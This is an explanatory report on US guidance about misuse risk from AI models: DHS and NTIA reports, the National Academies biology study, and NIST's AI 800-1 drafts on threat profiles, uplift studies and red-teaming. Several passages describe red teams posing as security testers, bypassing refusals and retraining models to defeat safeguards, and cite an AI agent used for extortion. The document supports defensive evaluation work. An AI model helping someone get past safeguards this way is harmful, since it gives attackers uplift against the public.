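FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* describes nonbinding DHS recommendations that include a standard set of questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop could not tell what this would involve. Such a test would be a useful start, but it would measure only what information a model gives out, not whether anyone could act on it. DHS also wanted red teams trained on specific CBRN threats if they passed background checks or held security clearances. Mary Ellen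 Callahan, who led the DHS office responsible, told FedScoop that AI companies wanted to do a good job on these risks but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

DHS's guidelines for critical infrastructure, also from April 2024, were for a different audience, the owners and operators of systems such as power grids. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the guidelines' three categories of risk: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and mistakes in designing or running AI. The first category includes malware that operates by itself, theft of intellectual property, and physical attacks with autonomous machines. As Security Affairs noted, operators were to consider their own sector and circumstances, since the same attack can matter far more in one place than another.

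An AI developer can learn from these guidelines what potential victims worry about, but not how much its own model would add to the danger. The order gave the White House 240 days from the guidelines' completion to coordinate steps towards making them compulsory. That deadline fell around the end of 2024, weeks before the order was revoked.

### NTIA's test for open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. The order directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, to assess whether this called for restrictions. NTIA received 332 public comments and published its answer in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

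NTIA considered only marginal risk, which it defined more narrowly than usual. To count, a risk had to meet three conditions:

1. It is greater with open weights than with a closed model, which users reach only through the developer's service.
2. It is greater than the risk from smaller AI models and from other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open models, over and above those already available.

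The invoice gang example shows how strict this is. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 6% of the gang's messages would lead to a payment if it used a new open model. The rate is already 2% with templates and a search engine, 4% with a closed model that refuses some requests, and 5% with an older open model. The new model is compared with the best alternative, so only one percentage point of the 6% is marginal. If the closed model also reached 6%, none of the risk would count, however much money the victims lost.

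This measure makes sense for a decision about open weights. A ban on publishing the new model would achieve little if the gang could do equally well with a closed one, and no one can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But it measures total danger poorly, and NTIA itself warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

NTIA wrote that no model then available, open or closed, offered uplift for CBRN weapons over information already on the internet. It also called the comparison between open models and other sources unclear on the same page, so the first statement deserves some caution. It noted that information may not be the main obstacle, since a weapon-maker still needs materials, equipment and skill. NTIA thought models might help cyberattackers most in the near term with phishing and other deception, but it doubted that all hackers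 would bother to change methods that already worked.

DHS's warning and NTIA's finding, three months apart, mostly concern different questions, though they look contradictory. DHS described what could happen as AI tools spread and improved, while NTIA compared existing models with a specific baseline, the internet. Quoting only one of them could make the danger in 2024 look either alarming or negligible.

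NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify either restrictions or a promise never to impose them. In the chapter *Recommendations*, it proposed that the government keep a list of possible risks, each with early warning signs, a threshold for each sign, and possible responses. The signs could be social as well as technical, such as the availability of certain physical materials, and the response could be to control those materials instead of the model. NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

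The chapter also shows how quickly the order's size threshold became outdated. NTIA took "tens of billions of parameters" to mean at least 10 billion. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion parameters, fell below that threshold but beat the older Llama 2 70B, which met it, on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters. NTIA accepted computing power as a rough first way to pick out models for closer inspection, but expected any numerical measure to become outdated.

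### The National Academies on biology

The order also had the Defense Department commission a study of AI and biological risk from the National Academies, private non-profit bodies that advise the government on science. They published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) in March, two months after the revocation. Their committee concentrated on specialised tools trained on biological data, so the study barely addresses whether a chatbot could coach a non-expert, the danger in the order's definition.

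The committee assessed uplift separately for tasks of increasing difficulty. Available tools could design simple harmful molecules such as toxins, but the likely harm would be local. The tools had limited ability to help make existing pathogens more dangerous. No available tool could design a completely new virus, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one to do so. A design would cause no harm until someone physically produced it, and AI tools did not necessarily make that easier.

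These findings describe the tools of early 2025, and the committee expected them to become outdated. It recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials watch for certain events and decide in advance what to check if each one occurs. For example, if scientists assemble a particular kind of dataset, officials look for AI models with a related ability, and if such a model appears, they reassess the risk. The committee chose data as the early sign because a model cannot learn such abilities without it. A weakness is that someone might assemble the data privately.

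The National Academies wanted these reviews to use "real-world threat models" covering four factors from an earlier study: how usable the technology is, how usable the result would be as a weapon, what the actors would need, and what could reduce the harm. These factors come much closer to a full threat model than the order's definition does.

### Categories before evidence

Critics often object that the order set categories of danger before anyone had shown that models posed them. Several organisations made a similar point to NTIA about restrictions on open models. In comments quoted in NTIA's *Background* chapter, the software platform GitHub argued that the available evidence on marginal risk did not justify government restrictions. The software industry group BSA wanted policy options considered only as that risk became better understood.

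Someone has to look for evidence of a danger. Even NTIA's reassuring statement about CBRN weapons depended on someone having checked. NTIA found that most research on models' abilities used models that developers had already released, so proof of a danger might arrive too late to withhold the weights. Getting evidence earlier requires testing unreleased models, and testers have to decide what to look for.

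The objection is much stronger against a ban than against a duty to test and report. If the category is mistaken, a ban would deprive researchers and businesses of a useful model, while a test would take some time and money and might produce results that correct the category. NTIA made the same distinction and opposed a ban partly because it would make evidence harder to gather. The order itself did not prohibit the release of any model.

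Later evidence supports some of the order's choices more strongly than others. By 2025 a criminal had used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations, which supports the order's inclusion of cyber misuse. The National Academies found that specialised AI tools posed a narrower biological danger than many people had feared.

But categories also determine what evidence goes uncollected. NTIA noted that people were already making sexual images of children, and of adults without their consent, using models far below the order's size threshold. A separate section of the order called for guidance on preventing such images, but the reporting requirement did not cover those models. The reply also depends on the tests being informative, which was doubtful without a stated baseline or a common description of the attacker. The order was right to require testing before there was proof, but it needed a fuller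 threat model to make the results useful.

### Revocation and the AI Action Plan

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, ending the presidential instruction behind the reporting duty (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). A later order, published at the end of the month, required officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write an AI action plan (Federal Register, 2025).

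The agency reports remained available for reference, though they had never bound developers. The National Academies had addressed their if-then strategy to the Defense Department and the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI in June 2025. According to a House Science Committee hearing paper (2026), CAISI was still supposed to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, so most of the order's misuse categories survived, but companies no longer had a duty to report.

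The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, described a race for global dominance in AI (see the extracts in CNAS's *Noteworthy*, 2025), but it also acknowledged that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national security risks. Bullock (2025) welcomed that passage in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*. The plan called for the centre to evaluate these risks in partnership with developers and, according to Cybersecurity Dive, for NIST and other agencies to prioritise recruitment for this work. It set no computing threshold, and the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), described its policy goals as nonbinding.

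Biden's order required companies above the threshold to tell the government about their tests, whereas the plan relied on voluntary cooperation. This may suit a company that wants the government's expertise, but it gives officials less information about one that prefers to keep its results private. The plan also left the details of the threat models to the evaluators.

The AI Action Plan continued another of the executive order's projects, screening purchases of synthetic DNA, and the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* supported including it. Biden's order had told agencies to make such screening a condition of their funding for life sciences research. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes a similar rule in a new national policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Under that rule,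 researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence.

NIST is to write the standards and tests for this screening, and it has warned that current tools could miss some sequences designed with AI. The policy applies to the production step, which DHS, NTIA and the National Academies all identified as an obstacle for an attacker. It puts the duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models.

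## NIST's draft on misuse risk: how a developer is to write threat profiles

Executive Order 14110 also required the Commerce Department to write guidelines for companies that test dual-use foundation models. NIST's draft on misuse risk, AI 800-1, was part of the response. The U.S. AI Safety Institute organised the draft around seven objectives. A developer should identify misuse risks, plan for them, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risks, reduce them before release, watch for misuse afterwards, and disclose how it does all this.

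Each objective has several practices, each with recommendations and a list of records that would show whether the developer followed it. A developer may use another method if it keeps similar records and explains why its method works at least as well. Threat profiles belong to Objective 1, whose three practices are to forecast what the model will be able to do, write the profiles, and estimate the risk in each.

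### Forecasting from proxy models

A developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so under Practice 1.1 it studies "proxy models", deployed models that probably have similar abilities. For example, a company planning a new coding model might choose its previous one and a rival's. The institute prefers proxies that many people already use and study, because they have a longer record.

The developer collects evidence on how often people misuse the proxies, how useful the proxies are for harmful or dual-use tasks, and how well their safeguards work. The evidence on safeguards helps explain the rest. If a company finds few cases of people using last year's model for extortion, the model may have been bad at it, its safeguards may have worked, or the company may have missed the misuse.

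Less similar models can be informative too. If a weaker model already helps extortionists, the new one probably will as well, so the developer should prioritize testing for that risk.

The developer then records which proxies it used, which of their abilities relate to misuse, and how it expects the new model to differ. The company in the example might write that its previous model completed three of the eight steps in a simulated break-in and that it expects the new one to complete five, with a plausible range of four to seven. Anyone can later check that forecast against the finished model, which they couldn't do with a vague claim that the model will be "more capable".

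Forecasts of this kind work best when each model is a modest improvement on the last. The proxies' record will not show an ability that no deployed model has, yet developers would most like to know in advance about surprising new abilities. The institute acknowledges that computing power, training data and the number of parameters are imprecise guides to dangerous abilities. When a forecast is uncertain, the institute advises developers to test more often during development and to consider preparing more safeguards.

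The draft also suggests letting outside experts experiment with checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. Forecasting therefore continues during training, even though the institute presents Objective 1 as work to do before developing the model.

### Two lists of what a profile contains

Under Practice 1.2, the developer uses the forecast to write its threat profiles before training, and should draw on real data, case studies or expert opinion. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists the parts of a profile both in this practice and in the glossary, but the lists differ. The table combines them, using an imaginary extortion group as an example.

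| Part of the profile | Where the institute lists it | Entry for the extortion group |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor | Practice 1.2 and glossary | Six criminals with moderate computer skills who want money |
| Malicious task | Glossary | Extort medium-sized companies |
| Chain of tasks | Practice 1.2 | Find a way in, steal files, encrypt the originals, negotiate, collect the ransom |
| Model's relevance to each task | Practice 1.2 | High for finding a way in and for negotiating, moderate for theft and encryption, almost none for collecting the ransom |
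| Way of using the model | Glossary | Through a paid account, while posing as security testers |
| Mechanism of harm | Glossary | The company cannot work without its files and fears their publication |
| Harm | Practice 1.2 | Ransom payments, lost business and exposure of customers' data |

A developer that followed only the glossary could name the malicious task without breaking it into steps. It might then overlook the difficulty of collecting a ransom, which could limit the group's income more than its computer skills do. If the developer instead followed only Practice 1.2, it would list every step but might not record how the group gets access to the model. The developer can monitor and close a paid account, but it can't do either if the group runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

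The mismatch also makes profiles harder to compare. NIST wants developers to share them with other companies and the public, except for sensitive details, so that each company does not have to start from nothing. If one company lists mechanisms and another lists chains of tasks, readers may not be able to tell whether the companies disagree about the threat or just used different headings. Filling in every row is the safest course until NIST settles on one list.

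Besides the profiles, the developer should record how it chose them, why it believes they cover enough, and how it will add new ones. NIST gives no test for adequate coverage. One rough check is whether the list would have included known cases. For example, a list limited to expert hackers would have missed the criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in 2025.

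### Estimating the marginal risk

Practice 1.3 has the developer estimate the likelihood and size of the harm in each profile, in words, numbers or both. The U.S. AI Safety Institute tells developers to consider how many malicious actors there are, what they want and what they can do. Developers should also consider existing obstacles, such as well-prepared victims or limited access to materials. They then judge how the model would affect attacks, for example by making them cheaper, more frequent or more effective.

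Suppose, with invented figures, that the extortion group's results depend on its tools as follows.

| Tools available to the group | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 5% | 1.0 |
| Existing models | 30 | 7% | 2.1 |
| The new model as well | 32 | 7.5% | 2.4 |

The number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, and the model's contribution is the difference between two rows. The new model is associated with 2.4 − 1.0 = 1.4 more successes a year compared with a world without AI, and adds 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3 compared with existing models. If each success costs the victim $400,000, the added harm is $560,000 a year on the no-AI baseline, almost five times the $120,000 on the existing-models baseline.

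The institute counts existing models among the group's tools, so its answer would be 0.3. That is reasonable for models that anyone can download, but much less so if the group relies mainly on the developer's own previous model. The developer could withdraw that model or improve its safeguards, and the group might then fall back towards 20 attempts at 5%. The institute does not distinguish between these cases, so a developer should state which existing models it counted and who controls them.

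The smaller figure is also harder to establish. If the true success rate with the new model could be anywhere from 6.5% to 8.5%, the added successes range from 1.08 to 1.72 compared with the no-AI baseline, which is clearly an increase. Compared with existing models, they range from −0.02 to 0.62, so the new model could have no effect or twice the effect originally estimated.

A trial would not easily settle the matter. It would need about 42,000 attempts in each of its two arms to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 7.5% from 7%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Distinguishing 7.5% from 5% would take about 1,500 per arm. This uncertainty matters more here than the estimate itself, and the institute asks developers to report it with their estimates.

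Even a perfect trial of success rates would miss part of the harm. If the group still made 30 attempts, the new model would raise its successes from 2.1 to 2.25, which is only half of the 0.3 increase. The other half comes from the two extra attempts. The harm also grows if the model attracts new criminals. With 50 such groups, the new model adds 15 successes a year in total. If five more groups also enter the business because of it, and they do as well as the rest, the total rises from 105 to 132, an increase of 27.

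Under the draft, the developer should keep a risk assessment for each profile and, when it is relevant and the information is accessible, compare past predictions with the actual effects of proxy models. This comparison could be the most valuable record in Objective 1. If a company predicted that its previous model would add 0.2 successes per group, and later evidence suggests 0.8, it has good reason to distrust its estimate of 0.3 for the new model. But few developers will know how many crimes their models contributed to.

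### From profiles to safeguards

Under Objective 2, developers turn the assessments into a plan. But in Practice 2.1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute tells them to match safeguards to the model's capabilities, and they use the profiles mainly when they revise the plan. The extortion group and a foreign intelligence service might both want a model that finds software flaws. Account monitoring could stop the group, but the intelligence service might avoid it by stealing the weights. A developer that plans by capability alone could choose one safeguard for both, so it should plan for each profile separately.

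The institute's examples of safeguards include removing dangerous material from the training data, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests, and blocking suspicious users. A developer can also release the model in stages. For the extortion profile, the developer might give the model to security professionals first, so they can fix flaws before criminals get the same help. If no practical safeguard is enough, the institute says it may be appropriate to delay development.

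Under Objective 3, the developer assesses the risk of theft separately, again starting from the profiles. The developer considers who might want the model's weights, how skilled they are and whether an employee might help them. If the plan depends on keeping the weights secret, the developer should build the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

### From profiles to tests and red teams

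In Practice 4.1, the developer tests the abilities relevant to its threat profiles and records which tasks it used. It can begin with cheap automated tests and move to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. An appendix to the draft describes five ways a test can relate to real misuse, shown here with examples for the extortion group.

| Relation to the misuse | Example |
|---|---|
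| Close match | Break into a real company's network with its permission |
| Safe substitute | Break into a realistic copy of such a network |
| One step of the chain | Find a way in, without stealing anything |
| Similar abilities | Solve general exercises in computer security |
| Easier task | Spot serious flaws in short pieces of code |

The easier tests are most useful when the model fails them, because a model that cannot find a flaw in ten lines of code will probably not find one in a company's whole network. If the model passes, it might still fail at the network, so the developer needs a harder test.

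The U.S. AI Safety Institute applies similar reasoning to single steps, treating weak performance on one step as strong evidence that a model cannot carry out the whole chain. This is less reliable for human misuse, because people may be able to do the steps the model cannot. If criminals can negotiate, for example, the model's failure at negotiation offers little reassurance. The profile should therefore record what the actor can do at each step without the model, which neither of the institute's lists explicitly requires.

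Evaluators should try to get the best possible performance from the model, for example by improving the instructions, adding software tools or training it further. If a threat actor could put in more effort than the evaluators did, the developer should allow for that when interpreting the results. The developer should also check whether test questions were in the training data, because the model may have memorised the answers.

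Proxy models are useful again at this stage. Suppose last year's model solved 12 of 40 security exercises and investigators found few gangs relying on it. That record is a fair guide to future misuse if the new model solves 13 exercises, but a poor one if it solves 30.

Practice 4.2 covers red-teaming, which tests the safeguards. The threat profile supplies the goal, resources and starting access that the red team should have. For the extortion group, the team might pose as security testers with a paid account and try to obtain a working attack on a practice network. Any substitute task should be at least as easy as the real one, including any difficulty that the safeguards add. Otherwise the team might fail at the substitute even though criminals would succeed at the real task.

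The institute also wants developers to find the lowest level of access at which the team succeeds. A model that resists attack through a chat window may be easy to misuse once customers can retrain it. A developer that knows this can restrict retraining and still release the model. The developer records the team's expertise, time, resources and results so a reader can compare the team with the actor in the profile.

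Objective 5 covers the release decision. The developer estimates the risk that remains after its safeguards, and considers leaving a margin of safety because attackers will keep learning after release. If it cannot manage the risk adequately, it decides whether to change or delay the release. Later reports of misuse should lead it to revise the profiles. For example, if a report described an extortionist who used the model only to read stolen accounts and decide how much to demand, the developer would add a new step to the chain.

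### What changed between the drafts

The U.S. AI Safety Institute published its first draft in July 2024. That draft had essentially the same seven objectives, but threat profiles had a somewhat different role.

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Order of work in Objective 1 | Profiles, impact, forecast | Forecast, profiles, risk assessment |
| Parts of a profile | Capability of concern, actor, malicious task | Actor, chain of tasks, model's relevance to each task, harm |
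| Acceptable risk | A threshold for each profile | Safeguards to match capabilities, in light of the company's risk tolerance |
| Red team | Independent outside experts | Independence is one factor in choosing the team |
| Release with too much risk | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |

The clearest improvement in the second draft is the chain of tasks. Under the first draft, a developer could write "extortion group, finding software flaws, ransomware" and have a complete profile. Under the second, the developer has to consider the steps that the model doesn't help with. The second draft also broadens the evidence for forecasts. Under the first, developers were to compare the new model with existing models' test results. The institute now tells them to look at actual misuse as well.

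In the first draft, the developer listed threats and then asked whether its model would be capable of them, whereas in the second it lists threats that fit the forecast of the model's capabilities. This saves effort on far-fetched scenarios, but if the forecast is too low, a real threat may never get a profile, and tests based on the profiles may not cover it. A developer can guard against this by keeping a short list of the threats it considered and left out, with the reason for each.

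The loss of the thresholds matters more, because a company could now choose its tolerance after seeing the results. Under the first draft, the company might have decided in advance to accept no more than 0.5 added successes a year per extortion group. The new model would pass when compared with existing models (0.3) but fail when compared with no AI (1.4), so the company would have had to defend its choice of baseline. Under the second draft, the release record should still show that the risk is within the company's tolerance, but none of its practices includes setting a level for each profile beforehand.

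The institute also changed its advice on accountability. The first draft advised developers to share information with independent recipients who had the power to publicise failings. The second draft advises sharing it with other developers, companies that use the model and others in the supply chain, and no longer mentions the power to publicise failings.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the notice that accompanied the second draft, lists other additions. These include more emphasis on marginal risk, advice for developers of open models, and appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse.

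### Public comments

NIST says more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. SIIA, a trade group for software and information companies, welcomed the draft. Abbate and Lekas, writing for SIIA, particularly liked its candid list of unsolved problems, including the difficulty of profiling malicious actors. NIST kept that problem on the list in the second draft.

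Other commenters wanted changes to the procedure. The *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) proposed rearranging the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The second draft kept the seven objectives in the same order, but it added a diagram matching them to stages of development and moved forecasting to the front of Objective 1.

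The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) raised three points that bear on threat profiles:

- The think tank wanted the institute to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. The second draft has no such division, though it does include suggestions for companies that build products on someone else's model.
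- It asked for guidance on systems of several AI agents, in which misuse can spread from one agent to the next. None of the second draft's 20 practices deals with these specifically. This gap looks worse now than it did then, since investigators found criminals developing malware with AI agents in June 2026.
- It asked for a way to report incidents after release. The first draft already advised developers to send verified reports to incident databases, and the second added a process for handling concerns from the public.

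The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI, was satisfied and wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

Comments on the second draft arrived in March 2025. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy praised the added detail on timing and the supply chain, and noted that some changes matched its earlier feedback. It asked for five more changes, listing risk thresholds first. The Institute for Security and Technology (2025) submitted material from its research on malicious use, AI in cybersecurity and past compliance failures in other industries.

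### Status in December 2026

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of the guidance. It released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. NIST continued the consultation after the revocation, updating its notice on 4 February and keeping the comment period open until 15 March. It had also based the draft on the National AI Initiative Act and on an October 2024 national security memorandum that directed it to issue such guidance.

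Early in 2026, NIST sought comments on AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models. In November 2026, it released a draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, which belongs to a different series. NIST does not seem to have announced that it has withdrawn AI 800-1 or replaced it with either document. It has published no revision in response to the March 2025 comments, including the one on thresholds. Developers can still use the January 2025 procedure, but they should cite it as a second public draft.

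## NIST's chemical, biological and cyber appendices: describing the attacker

The main text of NIST's draft on misuse risk tells developers to name a threat actor in every profile but gives little help describing one. Two appendices in the second draft supply more detail, Appendix D on chemical and biological misuse and Appendix E on cyberattacks. They describe attackers quite differently, partly because investigators have many cyberattacks to learn from and very few chemical or biological ones.

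### The attackers in Appendix D

The U.S. AI Safety Institute first separates states from everyone else. A state often has several expert scientists, plenty of money and specialised facilities, and it may want a weapon for strategic reasons. Other actors usually lack some of these advantages and may have different motives. For them the institute offers three illustrative profiles:

- an organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities
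- one person with advanced scientific training, such as a PhD in a relevant part of biology
- a lone actor or small group with malicious intent but limited expertise and resources

The developer can then assess each actor on four dimensions. Scientific expertise includes laboratory experience, contacts who can help, and tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice and rarely write down. Time includes any deadline the actor faces. Materials include suppliers, facilities and money. The last dimension is the ability to get and use AI models, for example by stealing the weights, retraining a model on private data or bypassing its safeguards.

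This last dimension is the main addition to older ways of describing attackers. It can change which actor looks most dangerous, and a developer that rated only scientific expertise would miss this. A trained scientist might understand every answer a model could give but stop at the first refusal, while a group with a good programmer might get past the refusals but not understand the answers.

The four dimensions don't include motive, but a developer should record it because it affects what an actor would attempt and how much risk the actor would accept. The three "illustrative" profiles also leave gaps. For example, a technician with modest training but daily access to a laboratory doesn't fit any of them neatly.

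The developer combines these three actors with threat scenarios, which NIST groups by type of agent: one that can spread from person to person, one that cannot, and one that is new or altered. Some of the nine combinations will be far-fetched, but a developer that lists them all is less likely to overlook one.

### Three kinds of barrier

Appendix D then considers what stands in each actor's way and whether a model could help.

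| Barrier | What it includes | What a model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Scientific knowledge, tacit skill and the ability to work out why an experiment failed | It could give detailed guidance and help with problems |
| Operational | Facilities, equipment, materials, money, staff and suppliers' checks on customers | It could help with planning, but it cannot supply physical things |
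| Motivational | Having the idea at all, believing it feasible, and fear of being caught or of breaking norms | It could make the task look manageable and reduce the need for accomplices |

Developers could easily overlook the motivational barrier, because testing whether a model's answers are correct doesn't measure it. Wrong but encouraging advice might persuade someone to attempt an attack they would otherwise have given up on. The need for accomplices also matters, because any of them might go to the police.

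An actor generally has to overcome all the barriers, so help with one of them may achieve little. Suppose, using invented figures, that an untrained lone actor has a 2% chance of overcoming the technical barrier and, after that, a 5% chance of overcoming the operational one. The chance of overcoming both is 0.1%. If a model raises the first figure to 10%, the overall chance becomes 0.5%. A trained scientist might start at 80% and 10%, or 8% overall. If the model raises the 80% to 90%, the overall chance becomes 9%.

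The model has multiplied the novice's chance of success by five and the scientist's by only 1.125, but the scientist's chance has risen by one percentage point and the novice's by 0.4 points. Novices would therefore add more successful attacks than scientists only if more than 2.5 novices made an attempt for every scientist who did. Developers rarely know such numbers, which is one reason Appendix D relies on the government for information about threats.

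### Choosing which scenarios to study

Developers cannot study every scenario in depth, so the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that they pick a set covering different scales of harm and judge each scenario on three factors.

- **Severity** is the harm if the attack succeeds. It is greater if the harm could spread beyond the original target or if doctors have no reliable treatment.
- **Counterfactual effect** is the risk that the model adds to what the actor could already do.
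- **Likelihood of overcoming barriers** is the chance that models will become able to help an actor past a particular barrier within the period under assessment.

A model that is very likely to give good laboratory advice may still have little counterfactual effect on a scientist who already knows the answer, but it could have a large effect on a novice.

The institute does not say how to combine the factors. One scenario might rate High for severity, Low for counterfactual effect and High for likelihood, while another rates Moderate, High and Moderate. A developer that ranked scenarios by severity would study the first, but one that required at least a Moderate rating on every factor would study only the second. Developers can record how they weighted the factors, and anyone reviewing the choice would need that record.

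The institute recommends that experts in both science and security make the judgments. It mentions the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It also suggests noting where the experts still disagree.

Many developers can skip much of this work. According to Appendix D, detailed profiles are mainly necessary when a model may give malicious actors chemical and biological capabilities beyond those already available to them. Otherwise, a developer can usually compare its model with proxy models or use an existing framework. This is sensible for a small company whose model is weaker than those anyone can download, because attackers would have little reason to choose the weaker model.

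A developer of open models can't claim the exemption merely because a competitor's product has higher test scores. If that product has strong safeguards and the developer's weaker model is free to download, the weaker model can still give malicious actors more capability than they could already get.

Before doing the detailed analysis, the developer also has to decide whether it qualifies, probably from quick tests. The institute warns that tests much easier than the real task are often of limited use in this field, because leading models already match human experts on them. If two models both score 95% on a biology quiz, their scores don't show which would help more in a laboratory.

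Comparisons with a proxy model also need care. In the institute's example, laboratory studies have found that model A provides sufficient uplift for a dangerous task, and model B does much worse than A on questions about laboratory problems. B's lower score doesn't show that its risk is manageable, because B could still provide too much uplift. Its developer would have better grounds for reassurance if B scored no higher than a model that had given people little help in a trial.

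### Cyberattackers in Appendix E

Appendix E groups attackers by motivation and sophistication, as computer security specialists already do. The main division is between hackers associated with states and criminals who want money. A developer can divide these groups further by goal, such as ransom or the theft of trade secrets, and by whether they build their own tools or use ready-made ones. Other attackers include brokers who sell access to other people's networks, political "hacktivists", and individuals who simply want to cause harm.

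The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends sorting attackers into broad groups because their differences matter, but a developer cannot predict what each attacker will do.

| Subject | Appendix D, chemical and biological | Appendix E, cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Main grouping | States and three kinds of non-state actor | Motivation and sophistication |
| How a model adds risk | It lowers barriers | It allows more attacks, more successful attacks or more attackers |
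| Evidence on past attacks | A few incidents, plus expert judgment | Regular data on attacks and their costs |
| Most direct test | Laboratory work, normally on a harmless substitute | Attacks on real or realistic systems in isolation |
| Publication | General methods and categories, with caution about detailed profiles | Full methods and estimates where possible |

Much of the contrast comes from the need for physical materials. Once software can do a step in a cyberattack, an attacker can repeat it thousands of times without a laboratory or a supplier. Appendix E therefore concentrates on scale, which a model could increase in three ways. "Automation" lets each attacker make more attempts, "attainment" makes each attempt more likely to succeed, and "accessibility" brings in new attackers.

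In the institute's example of automation, a model takes over work that uses 20% of an attacker's time. An attack that took 100 hours now takes 80, so an attacker can carry out five attacks in 400 hours instead of four, an increase of 25%. If harm grows in proportion, the model adds 25% to the baseline risk, which would be $100 million a year for a type of crime that costs victims $400 million a year.

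The three effects multiply. If the same model also raised the success rate by 10% and the number of attackers by 20%, harm would grow by a factor of 1.25 × 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.65, a 65% increase. Adding the percentages would give only 55%.

These sums are rough. The institute notes that the true effect could be smaller, because attackers may already have taken the easiest victims, or larger, because cheaper attacks may appeal to more criminals. It also says a full estimate may need to include what potential victims spend on defence. But 25% more attacks would not necessarily make them spend 25% more, so a developer should separate defence costs from the baseline before scaling losses with the number of attacks.

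Estimates based on past losses can also miss new victims. Some targets, such as a very small business, may not be worth a skilled criminal's time today but could be if an AI model did most of the work. The institute suggests using economic models of cybercrime to look for these cases. For rare but enormous attacks, it uses the usual method of multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood.

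The attacker's situation also determines how reliable the model has to be. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of attempts. An attacker who can try 20 times unnoticed has an 88% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Against a closely watched network, where the first failure raises the alarm, the chance stays at 10%. A profile limited to "moderately skilled criminals" doesn't distinguish between these two cases.

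### From a profile to a study

To measure uplift, a developer has to choose participants, tools and a task that match the attacker profile. For chemical and biological risks, the U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes three kinds of uplift study: computer-based tasks, planning a whole attack without physically carrying out any of it, and laboratory work. Laboratory studies provide the most comprehensive evidence but cost the most. The table shows how a developer might design a study for the lone actor or small group with limited expertise.

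| Part of the profile | Choice in the study | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limited expertise | Recruit people without laboratory training, and test their skills on the first day | Volunteers do not share the attacker's motives |
| One person or a few | Test both individuals and teams of two or three | Strangers may work together less well than friends |
| Time available | Allow as long as the actor would have, or make the task smaller | A short study may miss what people learn from failure |
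| Tools already available | Give the control group the internet and existing models | Some members may secretly use the new model |
| Dangerous task | Use a harmless procedure that needs similar skills | Experts have to judge how similar it is |

Compared with a study of novices, a study of trained scientists would need different participants, more specialised software for the control group and a harder task. Results from novices could not replace it, because the two groups face different barriers.

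*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends three groups for any such study: people working alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. The model-only group shows how much the person contributes. If people alone succeed 10% of the time but the model succeeds 40% of the time both alone and with a person, the participants are just passing on its answers, and an attacker's lack of skill offers the public little protection.

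The baseline in NIST's draft includes existing AI models as well as ordinary tools. A developer could add a fourth group that uses an older model, then report the new model's effect against both ordinary tools alone and NIST's broader baseline from a single trial.

The substitute task is harder to get right. Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on several characteristics to measure how alike they are, then checking whether results on the substitute predict results on similar tasks. They suggest requiring an R² above 0.25, so the prediction must explain more than a quarter of the variation in results but could leave almost three quarters unexplained. No one can ethically compare results on the substitute with results on the dangerous task itself, but this method is still better than just asserting that the two tasks are alike.

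The appendices measure the outcome with a ratio, U, which is performance with the model divided by performance without it. A U of 5 means people perform five times as well with the model. If nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, and the appendices treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, however, the control group may have failed by chance. If 2% of novices could succeed unaided, a control group of 30 would still have a 55% chance of containing no successes.

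The ratio also tends to be higher for novices. In the earlier example, U was 5 for the lone actor and 1.125 for the scientist. But the scientist's success rate rose by more percentage points, so a developer should also report the difference in success rates.

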